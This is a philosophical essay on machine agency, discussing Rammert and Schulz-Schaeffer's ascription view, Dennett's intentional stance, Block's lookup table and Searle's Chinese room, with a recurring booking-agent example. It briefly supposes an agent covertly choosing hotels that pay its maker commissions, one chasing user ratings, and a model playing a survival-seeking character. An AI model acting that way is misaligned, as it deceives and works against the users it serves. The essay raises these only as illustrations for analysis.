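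The argument from the code therefore threatens human options as well. List explains that, for the philosopher Helen Steward, to act is to settle something that was previously open, so a deterministic world would contain no agents. She concludes that the world is not deterministic. In a survey List cites, almost 60 percent of professional philosophers instead described themselves as compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world. The survey does not show how many of them would accept List's own theory, since some compatibilists drop the requirement that the agent could have done otherwise.

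Anyone who wants to deny options to machines but not to people needs a further difference between them. Rehak points out that people outside the machine set its purposes. This may matter a great deal for intentional agency, but it does not show that the machine had fewer alternatives. People do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Another possible difference is that most AI systems do nothing until prompted. List compares such systems to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time. The comparison seems fair, because the question is what the system can do once it is active.

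An agent can be predictable and still have options. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink at restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know his reasons, but he still has a choice. Unpredictability, in turn, does not require options. On the Copenhagen interpretation, nobody can predict when a particular uranium atom will decay, even though the atom makes no choice. A booking program that picked destinations at random would be harder to predict than one that always found the cheapest suitable ticket, but it would be much worse at responding to its user's needs.

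Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer nevertheless have good reason to be interested in unpredictability, because it changes how people use machines. The less users can foresee what a machine will do, the less they can treat it as an instrument that carries out commands, and the more they have to react to it as it reacts to them.

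## The view that intentions are ascribed to people and machines alike

People who have to react to a machine in this way soon start to explain its behaviour by what it wants or is trying to do. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer argue that people, too, count as having intentions because we ascribe intentions to them. This is their reply to the common objection that people really have intentions, whereas we only ascribe them to machines. They call their position pragmatist. They look at how people use words such as "wants" and "intends" to steer and interpret the behaviour of both people and machines, rather than asking what an intention consists of.

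### Reading intentions from outward signs

Nobody can see another person's intentions. When a colleague puts on her coat and picks up an umbrella, we infer that she means to go out, much as we infer from a chess program's moves that it means to take the queen. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer describe both as interpreting a black box, since we use outward signs to infer inner states that we cannot observe. They add, with some reservations, that people often interpret their own behaviour in the same way. For example, we may snap at a friend and work out only afterwards that we wanted to be left alone.

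Rammert gives the example of a twitching eye, which could be a reflex or an invitation to flirt. If the other person winks back and the first one laughs, they are flirting. If the other person looks away in embarrassment and the first one does too, they are treating the twitch as a nervous condition that it would be unkind to notice. Rammert concludes that the meaning of the movement depends on the whole sequence of reactions. This describes well how two people arrive at a shared understanding, but it is less convincing as an account of what the first person intended. He may have meant to flirt and lost his nerve, in which case he knows that the shared understanding is wrong.

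The black-box argument works well against anyone who trusts outward signs in people but dismisses the same signs in machines without giving a reason. However, there can be a reason to give these signs less weight in a language model, which has learned from human writing to produce the words by which people recognise each other's intentions. It would produce many of those words whether or not anything inside it worked like an intention, so they are weaker evidence of intention in a model than in a person. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer ask only whether interpreting people always differs fundamentally from interpreting machines, and the answer may still be no.

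### Motives and persons as social conventions

Their more ambitious argument is that intentional vocabulary is itself a product of society. They rely on the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who argued in 1940 that motives are the terms in which people interpret conduct, not fixed elements "in" an individual. For Mills, a motive is adequate if it satisfies whoever is questioning the act. If a woman says she is flying to Lisbon for a holiday, nobody asks further, but people would ask if she said she was going because it is Thursday. People learn which answers are acceptable as they grow up, and these answers vary with the situation, the period and the society. In a society without holidays, for example, she would have to explain her first answer too.

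The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann made the general claim that ascription constitutes actions. He called intentions fictions that people need in order to deal with each other or, less harshly, shortcut explanations good enough for everyday use.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer support this with a brief history of who has counted as an actor. They suggest that people at first credited gods and their earthly representatives with full agency. A god could provide the necessities of life, reward or punish at will, and follow plans nobody could understand. Ordinary individuals gained a similar status only gradually, as knowledge became open to checking, rulers came to govern in the name of the ruled, and markets let people pursue their own advantage. This sketch covers many centuries and leaves open whether people in earlier societies failed to see their neighbours as acting on purpose.

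In the late Middle Ages and the early modern period, the law extended legal capacity from human beings to associations and companies. In 2002 most German legal scholars still rejected the idea that a company could be criminally guilty, which English and American criminal law had already accepted. Until a reform in the 1970s, German criminal law did not recognise that a mental illness without a physical cause could remove a person's guilt. The point at which legal status begins can differ even within one legal system. In Germany a human being acquires legal capacity under civil law at birth, but criminal law starts to protect the unborn when the fertilised egg implants in the womb.

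This does not mean that people can decide at will who has intentions. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer use themselves as an example. They know that individual authorship is largely a modern invention, and that people can seek a scientific reputation only in a society with elaborate institutions. Yet they rely on authorship whenever they publish, and they insist that wanting recognition from their colleagues is a genuine motive.

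### Eight positions on machine agency

By 2002 researchers were using the idea of machine agency in very different ways. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer sort these uses by three contrasts:

- **Ascribed or observable:** agency is either something that people ascribe to a machine or an observable property of it.
- **Descriptive or normative:** descriptive work reports what machines do or how people treat them. Normative work, in their unusual sense of the word, sets out to turn machines into actors, either by changing our concepts or by building new machines.
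- **Any or advanced:** either every technology is a candidate, or only advanced technology such as robots and software agents.

Descriptive researchers interested in ascription study users. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, for instance, found that people unthinkingly apply social habits such as politeness to ordinary computers. With advanced machines, the ascription is more deliberate. In Alan Turing's test, a judge puts written questions to a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA played a psychotherapist. Less experienced players of an online game took Julia, a program Leonard Foner studied, for a young woman who liked hockey.

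Other descriptive researchers look at what machines themselves do. The sociologist Hans Linde argued that artefacts regulate people's lives as social norms do, and Latour and his colleague Michel Callon counted artefacts as actors because of their effects. Collins and Kusch argue that advanced machines can do no more than imitate actions that people always perform in the same way.

On the normative side, some researchers themselves ascribe intentions to people and machines alike. Callon and Latour also demanded a single vocabulary for people and things, and Donna Haraway wrote of cyborgs that are part human and part machine. John McCarthy, a pioneer of AI, and Dennett recommended describing complex machines in terms of beliefs and goals because doing so is useful. Engineers go further by building robots and software agents with properties modelled on human action, sometimes with sociologists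 in a field called socionics.

| | Agency as ascribed | Agency as an observable property |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive, any technology | Reeves and Nass | Linde; Callon and Latour on effects |
| Descriptive, advanced technology | Turing's test; ELIZA; Julia | Collins and Kusch |
| Normative, any technology | Callon and Latour on vocabulary; Haraway | (none) |
| Normative, advanced technology | McCarthy; Dennett | Robotics; agent technology; socionics |

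The empty cell is for people who try to build agency into any technology. If agency only means making a difference, everyone who builds a working device does this, but Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer remark that hardly any engineer would describe the job that way. Callon and Latour appear twice because they did two things, and combining them is risky. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer suspect that some of Callon and Latour's case studies report agency as an observation when it was a product of the vocabulary they used.

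The table helps show who disagrees with whom. Turing and Collins, for example, reach different conclusions about machines partly because Turing examines how a judge reacts, while Collins examines what a machine can do. But the table only classifies views, so it cannot show which column is right about intentions.

### How an ascription comes to look like a property

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer try to connect the two columns. They begin with Luhmann's claim that all action, including human action, rests on ascription. Over time, people agree on many patterns of ascription. Institutions adopt these patterns and children learn them, until they become common knowledge and people no longer notice that they are ascribing anything. To decide whether somebody acted, people look for the features that convention treats as decisive, such as whether she was awake and knew what she was doing, so the capacity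 to act looks like a property of the actor.

Companies illustrate this result. Lawyers once had to work out whether an association could own property separately from its members. Today, a buyer who finds a company's name in the land register concludes that the company owns the building, and would be puzzled to hear that people merely ascribe ownership to it.

The ascription becomes noticeable again where a convention has not yet settled or is weakening, as with machines. Krummheuer (2015) argues that people may treat the same device as a partner in communication, an active part of what they are doing or an opponent, and that this can change from moment to moment. People do not usually change their minds so quickly about whether a colleague is an agent.

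On this account, "ascribed" and "possessed" differ in how settled the convention is. People who say that a machine possesses agency are applying to it the conventions already settled for humans, while those who say that its agency is only ascribed are pointing out that others do not yet take it for granted. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer can therefore hold that all action rests on ascription and still say that certain programs of their day really possessed a limited intentional capacity.

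This view also lets sociologists investigate which machines people treat as acting, in which settings, and with what consequences. The answers may differ between a laboratory, an office, a courtroom and a home. Conventions that now cover only people may one day cover some machines.

### The scheme applied to generative AI

In *Extended Creativity*, Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues (2025) use the three levels to describe how people work with AI on creative tasks. They define intentional agency as acting purposefully, from a motive or after reflection, and call this capacity "often attributed rather than intrinsic". They support the definition by quoting Rammert's statement that "the species of reflexive and intentional action is allocated".

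The quotation does not support the definition. Rammert's sentence begins "On the third level of intentionality", so "allocated" seems to mean that such action belongs on that level. Earlier in the paper he writes that the brakes of high-speed trains "are to be allocated on higher levels", where the word can only mean "placed". He uses "ascribed" when he means attribution, in the very next sentence.

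The new definition also changes the theory. Saying that intentional agency is "often" attributed rather than intrinsic implies that it is sometimes intrinsic, and readers will naturally assume that this is so in humans. The original applied ascription to people too. Gaggioli and colleagues thus come closer to the everyday view that people have intentions and machines only seem to. They also leave out steering, which was the other way of meeting the criterion.

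Gaggioli and colleagues' examples follow the same pattern. Maria, a graphic designer, uses software that adjusts the brightness and contrast of many images at once, which they class as causal agency. Leo, a novelist, exchanges ideas with a language model that adapts its suggestions to his edits, which they class as contingent agency. They say that both systems operate at these levels, but they say only that people may perceive advanced language models as having intentional agency. This caution may be sensible, but it departs from Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer. Gaggioli and colleagues are wrong to say that the scheme was not developed with AI in mind, since the 2002 chapter discusses AI research at length.

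Schrape departs from the original in the opposite direction by treating intentional action as a capacity that a system may have. He thinks current chatbots may have it to some extent, but only in specific kinds of interaction.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), stay closest to the idea that agency is ascribed, but they do not accept that it comes in degrees. They consider the claim that AI models have "increasing agency" nonsensical, because they think agency arises in social interaction and depends on who can be held accountable. They examined six definitions of agents from 1990s AI and robotics research. All six included an agent's control over its behaviour, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any obligation to others. They also warn that companies have an interest in calling their models agents, since this may shift blame from the company to the model.

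The warning is reasonable, and it shows that a convention can become established for reasons that have little to do with the machine. The argument against degrees is weaker. An AI agent that finds its own route to Lisbon has more options than a cash machine, no matter who is accountable for the ticket. Timaite and Castelle show at most that accountability does not automatically increase with the number of options.

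### Whether people and machines still differ

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer hold that people and machines still differ even if ascription underlies all action. The conventions for ascribing intentions to adults are old, and courts, schools and everyday manners support them, whereas the conventions for machines are new and patchy. Schrape adds that the actors themselves differ. Each person draws, often unconsciously, on a lifetime of experience in many social circles, and a living brain maintains itself, unlike an AI system.

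For Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, however, differences in mental capacity matter only if they affect how people use intentional words. There is therefore still a contrast between people and machines, but it depends on our practices. If everybody began to treat chatbots exactly as they treat each other, the pragmatist could report the change but could not say that people were overlooking something.

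Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, reduce the contrast further. They describe Noah, a composite case based on research on sensors in child psychotherapy. During the COVID-19 pandemic he learned to wash his hands to protect his family, and over several years this became a compulsion. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate and alerts him when his stress rises, so that he can resist the urge to wash. Kropp and Renner use the case to argue that both people and machines show purposive as well as automatic behaviour. Noah's washing is a convincing example of automatic human behaviour. But they also claim that machine learning is more purposive than most human behaviour because it works by if-then rules. This does not follow, because a washing machine also works by such rules and is not more purposive than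 the person who loads it.

People and machines also differ in their role in ascription. Ascribing an intention is itself an action, so if ascription constitutes every action, it must also constitute the act of ascribing. This looks like a regress, in which every ascriber needs an earlier one. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, following the sociologist Steve Fuller, reply that we should start in the middle of an ongoing social life, not with a first actor. Children are born among people who already ascribe intentions to them and to each other, and they learn to join in. This removes the need for a first ascriber, but it still requires participants who can learn the practice and hold each other to it, and so far these have been people. A chatbot can produce the sentence "You seem to want a refund", but mostly people decide whether such a sentence counts as an ascription.

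### Whether a settled convention can be wrong

Before the German reform of the 1970s, courts could hold a defendant with a severe neurosis fully guilty because the illness had no physical cause. The reform did not change how well such defendants could control themselves, so it seems natural to say that the old convention had been wrong about them, not merely that it was replaced. Noah's case is similar. Kropp and Renner call responsibility a "productive fiction", but they also point out that he had neither the means nor the knowledge to protect his family. Even if his relatives made him feel responsible, he could not control the virus.

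A convention for ascribing intentions could also be wrong about a machine. Suppose everyone came to assume that booking agents try to save their users money. That assumption would be false of an agent that regularly chose the hotels that paid its maker a commission.

A pragmatist can answer that users would eventually notice and revise the convention. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer do say that people cannot construct things as they please, because things resist. But the agent would be favouring those hotels even if nobody ever noticed. The better answer is that convention determines what "trying to save money" means, and the facts then determine whether a given machine is doing it. This allows ascriptions to be wrong, but it also means that possessing an intention is more than having it ascribed by settled convention.

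The comparison with companies obscures this point. A company becomes a legal person when an official registers it, and there is no further fact that the official could have missed. Intentions are different, even in law. A statute can define what counts as intending to kill, but the court still has to find out whether the accused intended it, and sometimes gets this wrong.

Explaining how we ascribe intentions does not show that our ascriptions cannot be right or wrong. Infections exist even though doctors infer them from signs such as fever and historians can explain how medicine came to use the concept. If we infer inner states from outward signs, as the black-box argument claims, then there must be inner states for us to be right or wrong about. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that ascription makes those states what they are.

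Pragmatists can reply that intentions are like debts, which exist only because people lend and repay, yet someone can still be mistaken about how much she owes. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's remark about their own wish for recognition fits this reading, since they regard the motive as both socially constructed and genuine. Their remark is a good answer to anyone who thinks a constructed motive must be an illusion.

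But unlike a debt, a motive also has to explain what somebody does. If a scientist publishes to gain recognition, we would expect her to publish less, or differently, if journals stopped printing authors' names. If she carried on as before, we would have reason to doubt that recognition was her motive, even if she and all her colleagues sincerely said it was.

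## The view that useful prediction is enough for intentional agency

Saying that a scientist publishes to gain recognition implies predictions about what she would do if circumstances changed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that having beliefs and desires requires only that such predictions succeed. On his view, a machine has beliefs and desires if we can predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, and we don't need to find anything further inside it.

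### One chess move, predicted three ways

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explains the idea with a chess computer. To adapt an example he used later, suppose you leave a knight where the computer can take it, but it would then lose a rook a few moves later. You want to know whether it will take the knight.

From the physical stance, you apply the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, tracing the currents through its circuits until a move appears on the screen. This would work in principle, but the calculation is too long to be practical. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will not reply because it isn't plugged in.

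From the design stance, you ignore what the machine is made of and assume that each part does its job. You might learn from the program that the computer looks a few moves ahead for each legal move and adds up the pieces it would have left. You do the same calculation by hand and find that taking the knight scores badly. You then predict that the computer won't take it, and you will be wrong if the machine malfunctions.

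From the intentional stance, you predict that the computer won't take the knight, because you assume that it wants to win and knows that taking the knight would lose the rook. The prediction takes a few seconds and no knowledge of programming. But it will be wrong if the machine malfunctions or was poorly designed, for example to look only one move ahead. Dennett thought the risk worth taking because by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

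Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the general procedure. You first decide to treat something as a rational agent. You then work out what it ought to believe, which is mostly the relevant truths it has had a chance to learn. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion. Finally, you work out what it ought to want and predict that it will act to get it, given its beliefs. The prediction need not be exact. In a typical chess position, it narrows a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

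In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether a computer "really" has beliefs, because the predictions are the same whether we speak of beliefs or of stored information. In 1981 he went further, writing that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. List quotes a 2009 version, in which anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system.

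Without the words "usefully and voluminously", the definition would include everything. Dennett imagines someone claiming that the lectern in his lecture room believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put is correct, but we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

Dennett's criterion is therefore stricter than the interpretive half of Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's. They count a machine as having intentional agency if people interpret it through intentional vocabulary, but Dennett also requires that the interpretation help people predict what the machine will do. A toy dog whose owners say it loves them meets his criterion only if describing it this way helps them predict its behaviour.

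### What a thermostat believes

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, applies intentional vocabulary to a thermostat, about the simplest machine it could describe. The thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its only goal is that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on. McCarthy concedes that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and says he defends them partly as a provocation.

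The vocabulary is more useful in his account of his own central heating, which had several controls. One day it was too hot upstairs. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms there were too cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, the downstairs controller had tried to turn off the hot water but failed because a valve had stuck. Each explanation would lead a plumber to check a different part of the system.

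McCarthy thinks the same vocabulary can help even programmers who have a program's complete code. They usually cannot observe its exact current state, and a simulation of the program in its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. A statement about the program's beliefs may also cover more cases than any finite number of simulations.

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham used a light switch to show where intentional description stops being useful. We can describe the switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and flicking it as our way of telling it what we want. Shoham found this description coherent but pointless, since we understand switches well enough to explain them more simply in mechanical terms. He and McCarthy agree that intentional vocabulary is most useful for systems we only partly understand. They differ mainly in how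 much they care about defending it where it isn't useful.

If usefulness decides whether a machine has beliefs, though, the same machine could be a believer for a user who knows nothing about its workings but not for the engineer who built it. Dennett himself calls this result intolerable. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a way out, which he calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and it is not credible that a single chemical mechanism covers just these pieces of behaviour. They are united by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism covers everything the supposed belief explains. This difference between the animal and the thermostat doesn't depend on how much the observer knows.

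Dennett treats the difference between thermostats and people as one of degree. A simple thermostat's "belief" is barely about temperature, since an engineer could connect the same device to a water tank or a train and have it regulate level or speed. Suppose we let it see people shivering, tell it that it is in Winnipeg in December, and have it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, its internal states play more roles and the device suits fewer other jobs. Eventually we can hardly avoid saying that it has beliefs about heat and about this room, but Dennett sees no precise moment at which they begin. Although his criterion mentions only behaviour, he thinks that anything able to meet it in a rich environment must have a rich internal organisation.

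### Whether the pattern is in the eye of the beholder

Robert Nozick raised the charge of projection against Dennett with a story about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every movement on Wall Street from the positions of particles, without supposing that anyone there wants anything. We would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. It seems to follow that we are believers only for observers with our intellectual limitations.

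Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares in General Motors. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements or words, and the effect on the market would have been the same. All of these would be orders for 500 shares, and nobody can see this without the intentional stance. Dennett says that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would work if they did is an objective matter.

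In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes the notion of a pattern more exact. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular vertical bars, the sender can instead transmit the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" and list any exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

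A pattern can therefore be real and also noisy. If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, listing them one by one takes about ten bits each, or more than 2,000 bits in total, which is more than it takes to send the whole picture. But an efficient code can identify the wrong dots in about 730 bits, so describing the picture as bars with errors still takes fewer bits than sending it dot by dot. When half the dots are wrong, this saving disappears.

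To show how large the saving can be with an intentional description, Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Every cell is on or off, and at each tick it counts how many of its eight neighbours are on. With two it stays as it is, with three it is on at the next tick, and with any other number it is off. This one rule is the whole physics of the grid. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. Dennett cites an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a self-copying machine that contains such a computer. An observer could predict its next chess move in three ways:

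| Stance | What the observer keeps track of | How much there is |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Every cell at every tick | About ten trillion bits, recalculated perhaps a few hundred thousand times |
| Design | The symbols and states of the computer that the cells make up | The chess program and its working memory, one step at a time |
| Intentional | The chess position and the aim of checkmate | About 256 bits for the position, at four bits a square, plus a knowledge of chess |

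The physical prediction is certain, while the intentional one may fail because the program plays badly or stray cells damage the computer. But the intentional prediction lets the observer work out the likely move in their head.

McCarthy had already used the Game of Life to argue that other agents besides humans would need such shortcuts. He imagines robots that consist of Life cells and know both the rule of their world and its initial state. They could simulate their whole history, but only more slowly than it happens, so the simulation would never catch up with the present. And if a robot could calculate what it was going to do before doing it, it could do something else and make the calculation wrong. McCarthy concludes, without offering a proof, that a successful robot would have to predict other robots by assuming that they do what they believe will achieve their goals. If he is right,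 the intentional stance is useful to any observer that is part of the world it observes. Nozick's Martians can do without it only because the thought experiment sets no limit on how fast they calculate.

Dennett also compares the intentional stance with astrology, whose followers find elaborate patterns in events too. He says the difference is that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them. This is a good answer to the claim that beliefs and desires are a game people play with each other, but it is less good as an account of what a belief is, because many real patterns, such as the orbits of the planets, have short descriptions that don't involve beliefs. A pattern is intentional only if we can describe it by working out what it would be rational to do, given certain goals and information.

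### Rival interpretations

Two interpretations of the same person might work equally well and still disagree. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, whose interpretations of a woman called Ella agree about most things and predict her behaviour much better than chance. But Brown's implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she will not. Even if Brown proves right, this doesn't settle which interpretation is better overall, because Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong. Each observer treats the failures of their own interpretation as noise. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes Ella's real beliefs.

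This is a serious drawback for a theory of belief, since most of us think that Ella either intended to kill herself or did not. Dennett had remarked in 1981 that such standoffs are negligible in practice for people. McCarthy likewise doubts that radically different but equally good ascriptions exist for systems of practical interest, because otherwise we would find ambiguities about our acquaintances that we could not resolve. Dennett credits McCarthy with a comparison to codebreaking, in which a longer coded message makes it less likely that two unrelated solutions will both fit.

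Machines with narrow tasks give us less behavior to interpret. Suppose a booking agent usually finds cheap hotels. One user says that it is trying to save her money, and another that it is trying to get good ratings from users, who happen to like cheap hotels. Both interpretations may fit everything the agent has done so far. An engineer can often distinguish them by testing a case in which saving money would lead to a bad rating. Dennett argues that a series of such tests may also fail to decide between them. That is possible, but when two interpretations fit the ordinary cases equally well, we have reason to run more tests before concluding that neither is the true one.

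### List's amendment

List accepts Dennett's method but not his definition. He thinks many people will find the definition too "interpretivist" because it seems to put agency in the eye of the beholder. He treats the success of intentional explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. He compares this success to a driving licence, which indicates that its owner can drive but is not the ability itself. Similarly, physicists have reason to believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they do not think gravity consists in the success of their explanations.

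Under List's amendment, a discovery about a system's internal workings could outweigh the behavioural evidence that it is an intentional system. Dennett's definition rules this out, because any system that the intentional stance predicts usefully and voluminously is an intentional system, whatever is later found inside it. The amendment also requires List to explain what predictive success is evidence for.

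His account of free will goes some way towards this. It has three conditions, which he considers necessary and together sufficient, perhaps with some fine-tuning:

- **Intentional agency:** the system can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from, at the level of description that treats it as an agent.
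- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List takes beliefs to be representations of how things are, and desires to be representations of how things should be or rankings of possible outcomes. He argues that we have good reason to regard many AI systems as having both, because describing only their low-level algorithms would not capture what they can do. The existence of an algorithmic description doesn't count against this view, since people can also be described in terms of their neurons.

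For an intention to causally control an action, the action must be one that would not have happened without the intention, and would still have happened with it in slightly different circumstances. Both conditions hold when List raises his arm to vote yes in a committee because he intends to vote yes. The exact state of his neurons explains the vote less well, because many other states would have led to the same vote.

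We can apply the same test to the agent that books a trip to Lisbon. Suppose it switches to a night train after reading that the flight is full. To pass, it should still switch if the same news is worded differently or comes from another website, but not if the flight has seats. If it passes, the information that the flight is full explains its choice better than any list of numbers in the computer's memory. If it switches only when the message contains a certain phrase, the phrase explains the choice better.

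List adds that engineers have a reason to build systems that meet his conditions, since people who ask why a machine did something usually want an answer in terms of goals and information. This doesn't show that any existing system meets the conditions. List's stated aim is to set out the criteria, not to settle whether current systems have free will.

### Language models and the characters they play

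Critics of intentional talk about language models point out that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users, or to the same question in different words. They suspect that it is a "stochastic parrot" that produces likely sequences of words without believing any of them. List replies with an argument from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training rewards a model only for predicting text well, but accurate beliefs about the world may well help it do so. Whether a given model has developed such beliefs is then largely an empirical question, and researchers have begun to look for them inside models.

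Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, argues more cautiously that the intentional stance lets us call an AI system an agent in so far as it adjusts its behaviour as though it had beliefs and goals, without deciding whether it really has them. He gives two tests of agency, which he regards as essentially equivalent: whether it is useful to describe the system in terms of mental states, and whether it adapts robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program can pass the first test but fail the second, since it is useful to say that it wants to protect its rook, yet it can do nothing outside chess. Ward notes that language models, by contrast, work in many settings but may change their behaviour in response to irrelevant features of a prompt.

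Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. A language model continues text, and if the text so far is a conversation with a helpful assistant, the model produces what such an assistant would probably say next. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers yes or no to each question, and finally names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, whereas a person playing fairly would have had one object in mind from the start.

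The example shows that fluent talk of having made a choice is not enough to show that a system made one. It is also the kind of evidence that Dennett's method calls for, because we can use "it is thinking of an elephant" to predict the repeated reply, and the prediction fails. The outcome could be different for a system that wrote its choice in private notes before the first question and kept them. The example also does not show that chatbots lack goals of every kind. If we restart the booking agent many times from the same point and it looks for a cheap way to Lisbon each time, we can predict its behavior from that goal, which we could not do from the supposed choice of an elephant.

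We say that an actor playing Macbeth only pretends to want what Macbeth wants, because we can also predict the actor as a man with wishes of his own, who will stop the performance if the theatre catches fire. Shanahan and his colleagues don't think that a language model has a hidden self of this sort behind its characters. Without one, the comparison with acting gives us less reason to dismiss a chatbot character's goals. If those goals predict which tickets the system buys with real money, a follower of Dennett needs nothing more to attribute them to the system. Shanahan and his colleagues also warn that a system that merely plays a character bent on survival could do real harm.

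We still have to say what has the goals. The model is a fixed set of numbers that may serve thousands of users at once. A character, such as a polite travel assistant, can appear in many conversations, and a different model could play it. A running conversation is one use of the model, together with the text so far. List's view that choices belong to the agent as a whole rules out the hardware but doesn't decide between the model, the character and the conversation.

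If we attribute goals wherever doing so best predicts behaviour, whether a goal belongs to the conversation, the character or the model seems to depend on the goal. The wish to reach Lisbon by Thursday for under 300 euros belongs to one conversation, since it doesn't help us predict what the same model is doing for anyone else. A tendency to be polite belongs to the character if it disappears when the model plays a rude one. An aversion to helping with a certain crime is best attributed to the model if the model refuses whichever character it is playing. Dennett's criterion allows all three to be intentional systems. People attribute goals in a similar way to a company, a department and an employee without supposing that only one of them can have goals, though anyone who thinks there must be a single agent in the machine will find this account unsatisfactory.

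### A table with every answer in it

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any test of conversation with almost no internal processing. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of, say, an hour's length and store them all in a table. When the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would seem as intelligent as the people who wrote the entries, but it only looks up their replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

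This directly opposes Dennett's definition. According to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system we can predict and explain in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". By that standard, Block's machine has beliefs.

Dennett's remarks in *True Believers* suggest a reply, although he doesn't discuss the table there. He points out that a modest increase in what a system has to handle tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over. If a user can say any of 20 sensible things at each turn, a table for conversations of 100 turns needs about 10<sup>130</sup> entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The brain is finite and quick, so it must rely on compact principles that can deal with new cases. The same is true of a language model, even one with several trillion adjustable numbers. If a machine that could exist behaves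 well over a wide range of situations, that is therefore strong evidence that it does more than look up answers.

This successfully defends the method but doesn't save the definition, because Block only needs the table to be conceivable. If we would stop saying that a machine has beliefs on learning that it contained such a table, then having beliefs is not the same as being predictable. List can say this because he treats behaviour only as evidence. However, his own tests do not clearly exclude the table. Its replies would change appropriately with the news about the flight, and the shortest account of them might still mention beliefs and goals. To exclude the table, he would have to add a requirement about how the system gets from information to action.

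Block argued that the only intelligence the table displays is that of its programmers. It outputs a suggestion to take a night train because a programmer thought about what a traveller would want to hear and wrote that answer down.

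## The view that machines only borrow human intentions

Some philosophers and sociologists apply Block's verdict on the lookup table to every machine. They accept that machines do remarkable things, and often also that attributing beliefs and goals to them helps us predict what they do. But they hold that any meaning or purpose we find in a machine belongs to the people who made it or use it. They give several reasons, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

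### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

John Searle, the American philosopher best known for this view, distinguished three uses of intentional words with examples about thirst. If I am thirsty, I want to drink, and my desire is about drinking regardless of what anyone else thinks. Searle called this intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence "J'ai soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use the words that way, so its intentionality is derived. A gardener who calls the lawn thirsty just means that the grass is dry. Nothing in the lawn is about water, so Searle regarded this "as-if" intentionality as a figure of speech, not a kind of intentionality.

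On Searle's view, a booking agent has no intrinsic intentionality. The words "Lisbon, Thursday, 280 euros" on its screen are about a flight because people use such words to talk about flights. A user who says the agent wants to save her money is speaking as the gardener does. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) call a language model's intentionality second-order derived, because the model takes its meaning from texts that got theirs only from their writers. They speak of a third order when a model writes out a plan that then shapes its next steps.

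These labels do not show that the agent's goal is only a figure of speech. To show that, Searle needs an argument that nothing in a computer is about anything in its own right.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules as a computer follows a program, and passes out correct answers in Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the program enables him to pass the Turing test in Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word of it. Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese merely by running such a program, because it has nothing, as a computer, that the man lacks.

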